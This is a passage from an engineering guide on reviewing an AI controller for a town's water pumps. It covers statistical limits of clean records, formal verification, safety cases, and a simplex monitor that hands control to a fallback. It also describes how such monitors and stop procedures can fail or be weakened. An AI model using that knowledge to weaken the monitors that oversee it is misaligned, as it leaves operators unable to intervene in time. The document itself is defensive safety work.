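Suppose the AI controller runs for 90 days and nobody sees an unsafe decision. At 96 decisions a day, that makes 8,640. If each has the same chance p of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^8,640. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^8,640 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/8,640 ≈ 0.035%

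The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A rate of 0.035% sounds tiny, but a year has 35,040 decisions:

35,040 × 3/8,640 ≈ 12

The clean record is compatible with up to about 12 unsafe decisions a year. The controller would have to run for three years without an unsafe decision to lower that limit to one a year.

Successive decisions aren't independent either. On the evening the gateway froze, one fault produced twelve bad setpoints in a row. If faults last for an evening, the team has 90 independent observations, not 8,640. The bound becomes 3/90, or about 12 bad evenings a year, each with several unsafe decisions. By the same reasoning, Yokogawa's 35 days can't rule out one bad day in 12, though a member of the plant's staff put the controller's reliability at "100%".

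Emergencies weaken the result further. If the town has one large fire a year, there is a 78% chance that 90 days will include none, and the record then contains no evidence about fires. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that a grid operator may go a whole career without performing some of the most important emergency tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the controller mishandles fewer than one fire in ten, the team needs 29 fires without a mistake, because

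0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

Testing the controller on 29 fires would take 29 years in the town but an afternoon in a simulator. The simulated fires should differ in size, hour and starting level, because 29 copies of the same fire amount to one test. Even then, the result holds only for fires like the simulated ones.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice an unsafe decision. A person won't check 8,640 setpoints carefully, so a program should compare each one with the rules from the table of unsafe control actions, using the pressure gauge as well as the reading the AI received. The count also restarts with every new version. The cooling controller in the Trane trials retrained itself daily and made a decision every five minutes, so each version made at most 288 decisions. After a day with no unsafe decisions, the upper bound on the chance that any one decision is unsafe would still be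 about 1%.

### Proving what a controller will do

Tests cover examples, and the dangerous combination may not be among them. Formal verification is a way to prove mathematically that a controller obeys a rule for every input in a given range. Suppose a very small network calculates the pump flow like this:

h₁ = max(0, 1,500 − volume)

h₂ = max(0, price − 50)

flow = 500 + h₁ − 4·h₂

The electricity price runs from 0 to 100 euros, and the pumps cap the flow at 1,000. Neural networks commonly use units like h₁ and h₂, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. The team wants to prove that the flow is at least 800 m³ an hour whenever the volume is 1,100 m³ or less. In that range h₁ is at least 400 and h₂ at most 50, so the flow is at least

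500 + 400 − 4 × 50 = 700

The calculation shows that the proof fails at a volume of 1,100 m³ and a price of 100. If the vendor changes the 4 to a 2, the minimum rises to 800, and the rule holds for every volume and price in the range.

In a larger network, working out the range of each unit separately combines worst cases that can't occur together, so the resulting ranges are too wide to prove anything. Verification programs then split the problem into cases, according to which units pass on a number and which give zero. With 300 units there are up to 2^300 cases, so the programs have to rule out most of them in bulk. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, each with five inputs, follow certain rules. Newer programs can handle far larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether a small change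 to one particular input can alter the result.

It is harder to prove that the tank stays above its reserve all evening. The program has to follow every possible state of the tank through each 15-minute step, and the range of states tends to widen with each step. The standard test problems for such proofs involve up to about a dozen physical quantities and controllers with at most a few hundred units. One tank and a small network would fit within those limits. The Trane controller would be much harder to verify because it has 62 inputs and several networks that vote together, and each day's new version would need a new proof.

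A proof about the network also covers only its response to the reported tank volume, which may differ from the actual volume. On the evening the gateway froze, even a perfectly verified controller would have drawn the tank down. The town therefore still needs the age check on readings and the local controller's limit on how far the tank may fall. An engineer can verify both by reading a few lines of code.

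## Deciding on deployment and when to repeat the review

The review team now has dozens of findings, and its tests have settled only some of them. Someone has to decide whether the AI controller may run the pumps, and on what conditions. This decision is much easier if the team records, for each finding, what has to change and how to check that the change was made.

### Writing a finding that someone can act on

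"Communications with the tank should be more robust" is a poor finding because nobody can tell what would satisfy it, so somebody will eventually mark it as done without knowing whether the problem is fixed. A useful record of a finding has six entries. The example below covers the radio link that the AI controller shares with its fallback controller.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The radio link drops while the pumps are off. Both controllers lose the tank level, so handing over to the fallback controller doesn't help. |
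| Hazard | Low tank, 22 minutes after the link drops |
| Evidence | On the test bench, unplugging the radio disabled both controllers |
| Owner | The control engineer, by name |
| Remedy | A cable from the level sensor to the local controller, which also runs the fallback program |
| Closing test | Unplug the radio with 1,200 m³ in a simulated tank and demand at 800 m³/h. The tank must stay above 900 m³. |

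Laying the cable doesn't close the finding. It stays open until the test succeeds, and someone other than the owner should run the test.

The owner has to be one person with the budget and authority to make the change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents used inside AI companies, not physical plants. It found four tasks, including pausing or restricting a system, that the companies' published safety frameworks assigned to nobody. The companies may have owners they don't disclose, but a utility can check its own records.

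### Ranking without invented probabilities

The team ranks findings by their worst consequence, and then by how soon the harm would occur, which it can calculate from the plant's volumes and flows.

| Finding | Worst consequence | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can bypass the float switch from the AI's network | Serious: the tank overflows | 7.5 minutes |
| The AI controller and the fallback controller share a radio link | Serious: too little water for firefighting | 22 minutes |
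| The AI controller replaces the operator's setting during a fire | Serious: the tank runs dry during the fire | 55 minutes |
| Repeated retraining lowers the pressure in the mains | Serious: contaminated water | Months |
| The AI controller and the well's controller have different targets | Limited: the town overuses its well | Months |

Each of these times is calculated from the worst state the rules allow. For example, 55 minutes is how long the stored water lasts if the AI controller stops the pumps at 1,200 m³ while the town and the firefighters together use 1,300 m³ an hour.

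Many organisations also rank hazards by probability. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), combines a hazard's severity with its likelihood. The town could do this for pump failures, but it has no records from which to estimate how likely the radio link is to fail at the worst moment.

Suppose the radio link failure would cost €2 million, and an engineer guesses that it happens once in 1,000 years. The expected cost is €2,000 a year. Overusing the well costs €20,000 every five years, or €4,000 a year, so the town would fix that first. If a colleague instead guesses once in 100 years, the expected cost of the radio link failure is €20,000 a year, and the town would fix the link first. The order of repairs depends on which guess the town uses, and it has no measurements that favour either one.

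Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank their hazards because estimates made without operating data would give a false impression of precision. A utility has to rank its findings to decide what to repair first. It can use measured frequencies to choose between findings with similar consequences and times, for example by moving a radio dropout up if the log shows it happens every week. It should never move a serious finding down because of a guessed frequency.

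### The order of remedies

For each finding, the team considers remedies in a fixed order. It moves to the next remedy only if the current one is impossible, isn't enough by itself, or would make the AI controller pointless.

| Remedy | Example in the town | What has to work in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the connection or the authority | Take the float-switch bypass off the network | Nothing |
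| Add an independent interlock | A relief valve that opens when pressure in the main is too high | The valve |
| Limit commands and how fast they change | The local controller takes five minutes to bring the pumps from full flow to zero | The local controller |
| Add a fallback controller | Conventional pumping at full flow | The level reading, the switchover and the fallback controller |
| Add alarms, training and procedures | An alarm and a monthly drill | The sensor, the alarm, and an operator who notices, understands and acts in time |

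The remedies are in this order because those further down the list need more to go right in an emergency, as the last column shows. MIL-STD-882E uses a similar order, with warning devices near the bottom and procedures and training last.

Training can't protect a fire reserve that lasts 22 minutes when operators need 65 minutes to take over. Projects are still often tempted to start at the bottom, with training, because a session takes an afternoon and lets them close a finding the same week.

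The remedies at the top have drawbacks. Taking away the AI's authority also takes away some of the savings. An interlock can create a new hazard, as the float switch does when it stops the pumps at full speed. Separation helps keep an interlock simple, and Canadian nuclear regulation requires safety systems to be completely separate from control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. The team should still put every remedy through the same hazard analysis as the AI controller.

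### Switching to the fallback while there is still time

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain a general arrangement in which a main controller that nobody can fully verify acts freely until a simple monitor detects danger and hands control to a trusted backup. The version with a hard switch between the two controllers is called the simplex architecture. The F-16 had a human pilot, but the arrangement also suits AI because the monitor can work without any information about how the main controller makes its decisions.

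The Boeing 777 has a related arrangement. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes the aircraft's complex normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

In the town, the arrangement works like this:

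1. The AI controller sends its setpoints to the local controller as before.
2. A small monitoring program in the local controller reads the tank level through the new cable.
3. If the level falls to a threshold, or the reading is too old or doesn't match the flow, the program stops accepting the AI's setpoints.
4. The fallback controller gradually brings the pumps to full flow.
5. An alarm tells the operator, who decides when the AI controller may resume.

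The hard part is choosing the threshold. A tank with 901 m³ in it still has its full fire reserve. But if the pumps are off at peak demand, they can't speed up fast enough to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act while

time to the limit > detection time + switching time + recovery time

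The monitor accepts readings up to five minutes old, so detection can take five minutes. Switching takes one more, and the pumps then need four minutes to match peak demand. In those ten minutes the tank can lose at most

800 × 10/60 ≈ 133 m³

The threshold therefore must be at least 1,033 m³. The simulator's predictions were up to 90 m³ too high, so the team adds 90 m³ and rounds the total up to 1,130 m³. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same technique of basing a margin on the fastest possible change and the length of a time step.

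This also affects how low the AI controller may draw the tank. One setpoint of zero at peak demand removes 200 m³, so it has to stop drawing down at 1,330 m³ or its normal commands will trigger the monitor. Based on the tests alone, the limit was 1,230 m³. The higher limit also covers a jammed sensor, which takes 15 minutes to detect. With five more minutes for switching and recovery, the tank would fall from 1,330 to about 1,063 m³, or 973 m³ after allowing for the simulator's error.

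### How the fallback arrangement can fail

The monitor can switch too late if one of the three times grows. If a technician who is tired of alarms about late readings raises the permitted age of a reading from five minutes to ten, the tank can lose another 67 m³ before the pumps catch up, and 1,130 m³ is no longer high enough. Requiring a manager's permission for the handover has the same effect. Carlucci and colleagues describe stop commands that come too late because the organisation's procedure takes too long.

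Requiring an operator to agree before the AI resumes prevents repeated switching. If control returned to the AI as soon as the tank was back above 1,130 m³, a persistent fault in the AI controller would make the pumps stop and start about every 17 minutes. As a second safeguard, the tank should have to reach a higher level, such as 2,000 m³, before the AI can resume. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the traditional Simplex architecture never returns control to the main controller. With that design, the town would lose the savings after a single radio fault.

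Unnecessary switching also does harm, because staff may disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the F-16 system off. The system's designers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then set the system to act later than the pilots did. The town's equivalent is the 200 m³ margin between the AI controller's limit and the monitor's threshold.

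The least visible failure is a fallback controller that nobody maintains. Suppose wear has reduced the pumps' maximum flow from 1,000 to 780 m³ an hour. The AI controller rarely needs maximum flow, so nobody notices. If the monitor switches to the fallback controller at peak demand, when the town uses 800 m³ an hour, the tank's level keeps falling even though the switch happened on time. The company should run the fallback controller for an hour every month and measure the pumps' maximum flow.

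The previous version of the vendor's model would be a poor fallback, because it probably shares some of the new version's mistakes. *GURU* (2026) notes that in nuclear plants' digital controls, the established defence against shared software faults is to use a different design.

The arrangement also costs money and adds parts that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough.

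### Making a safety case and attacking it

A safety case sets out a claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. A short safety case for the town follows.

The claim is that while the AI controller sets the pump flow, the tank keeps its 900 m³ fire reserve unless there is a fire or a burst main.

| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
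|---|---|---|
| The AI controller can't keep the pumps off once the tank is down to 1,130 m³ | Tests of five faults and their pairs, starting at every minute of the cycle | Demand stays below 800 m³/h |
| The monitor knows the true level | Tests with frozen and jammed readings | The sensor measures usable water |
| The fallback controller can refill the tank | Full flow of 1,000 m³/h, measured last month | The pumps stay in this condition |

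People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, investigated a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The accident did not involve AI. The fatal flaws were in the fuel and hot-air systems, and were already there when the aircraft's recent safety case was prepared. He found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that the bias towards supporting evidence is inherent in the format, and that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

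An outsider can still challenge a written case line by line, so the chair should give one person the job of trying to prove its claim false. A control engineer from a neighbouring utility would be a good choice, and should have a week for the work and access to every test result.

In the town, this person attacks the second argument. Suppose a technician replaces the level sensor with one that also measures the 300 m³ below the outlet pipe. Its readings are fresh and rise and fall exactly as the flow predicts, so they pass both checks. But when the monitor reads 1,130 m³, the tank holds only 830 m³ of usable water, so the handover would begin with part of the fire reserve already gone.

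The remedy is a second float switch, mounted at the height corresponding to 1,130 m³ of usable water and wired to the local controller. It triggers the same handover whatever the sensor reads. The team adds the switch to the case and repeats the tests.

### Four possible decisions

The chair recommends one of four outcomes for each use of AI that the company has requested.

| Requested use | Outcome | Reason |
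|---|---|---|
| The AI controller sets the pressure in the mains | Reject | Each retraining could lower the pressure further, and the vendor has no data that the AI hasn't influenced |
| A second vendor's AI controller runs the well | Advice only | The two controllers together can make the tank swing, and nobody has tested them with lower gains |
| The AI controller sets the pump flow | Limited control with conditions | The safeguards work on the test bench, but the evidence from the live plant is thin |
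| The pump-wear forecast advises the maintenance planner | Full approval | Harm takes weeks, and a technician also measures vibration every month |

Full approval means that the AI may do everything the company requested, which for the pump-wear forecast is still only giving advice.

Limiting the controller to giving advice suits the well because the operator can see both flows and has hours to compare them. It would not have helped with the frozen gateway, so it is not a safe compromise for every doubtful case.

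Sharma and Pursiainen draw on recent international standards to argue that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control back in time. The AI controller meets that test only with its safeguards in place, so the conditions for limited control are:

- The cable and the second float switch have passed their closing tests before the AI controller starts.
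- The AI controller keeps the tank above 1,800 m³ for the first eight weeks. The company may then lower the limit in steps, but never below 1,330.
- The operator switches the AI controller off as soon as the fire brigade phones.
- The approval expires after 12 months unless the chair renews it.

The decision must also name who can reduce the AI's authority. Carlucci and colleagues found that the AI companies' published frameworks give someone the power to expand a system's use but give nobody the power to cut it back. In the town, any operator can switch the AI controller off without asking, and the shift supervisor can restrict it to advice. Giving it more authority requires the chair's agreement.

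### Who may accept the remaining risk

Some risk remains even after the controller passes every test. A large fire during a power cut could still empty the tank. Someone has to accept that risk in writing, and it should be a person who can refuse it and pay for the alternative. In the town, that is the head of the water company.

The project manager shouldn't accept the risk of deploying the controller, because refusing would delay their own project. The vendor shouldn't accept it either, because it doesn't bear the consequences. An operator who approves a setpoint hasn't accepted the risks of the whole design. The chair of the review also shouldn't accept the risk, because someone who has accepted a risk will find it harder to report later that it has grown.

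People who would be harmed should also have a say. MIL-STD-882E requires a representative of the system's users to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. For the fire reserve, the fire brigade could be that representative.

Cost and schedule make it hard to refuse deployment. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. One of the engineers later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. A team reviewing an AI controller can end up in the same position in the last week of a project.

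Setting the pass marks before the tests makes this less likely. Calculating the cost of a delay also helps. If the AI controller saves €40 a day, waiting six weeks for the cable costs €1,680, which is a small sum compared with the harm of leaving a town's firefighters without water.

Delaying deployment can also create safety risks, for instance if the old automation is failing. The project team can then present evidence of those risks, and the chair can compare them with the risks of deploying. If the company grants a temporary exception, it should expire on a fixed date, when the AI switches off by default.

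### What reopens the review

The approval holds only while the assumptions in the safety case do, so the company has to monitor them.

| Trigger | Threshold in the town | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any new version | Bench tests, and the checks on its response to falling levels |
| Changed plant | A new sensor, pump, gateway or large customer | The threshold calculation and the affected interface checks |
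| Conditions outside the operating envelope | Demand above 800 m³/h | Immediate handover to the fallback controller, then the simulation |
| A change in overrides | 20 or more in a month, or none | Operator interviews and the exercise with wrong recommendations |
| Near miss | The monitor takes over for any reason except a planned test | The loss scenarios for that hazard |

A model update needs less work if the monitor and the fallback controller stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify them again when the primary controller changes. But this applies only to the hazard the monitor checks for. A new version that changes the flow more abruptly could still damage the main without bringing the tank near 1,130 m³.

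A change to the plant can invalidate the threshold without anyone noticing. If a new brewery raises peak demand from 800 to 900 m³ an hour, the tank empties faster and the pumps need half a minute longer to catch up. The threshold must then rise to about 1,150 m³ and the AI controller's limit to about 1,375 m³.

The number of overrides needs a baseline. Suppose operators normally override about ten of the 2,880 setpoints in a month. If nothing has changed and the overrides are independent, a month with 20 or more would happen by chance about once in 24 years. A month with none is even less likely, and may mean operators have stopped checking.

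If the monitor takes over, something has gone wrong that the other safeguards missed, even when the tank stays above its reserve. The team should find out what it was before the AI controller resumes.

Some changes are too small to trigger a new review. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions could accumulate, staff could delete warnings that never seem to catch anything, and reviewers could face more work with no more time. Each adjustment would be reasonable but would reduce safety. The researchers derived this pattern from public documents and didn't observe it in a company. A utility can check for it cheaply once a year by comparing every limit, alarm and permission in the plant with those in the original approval.
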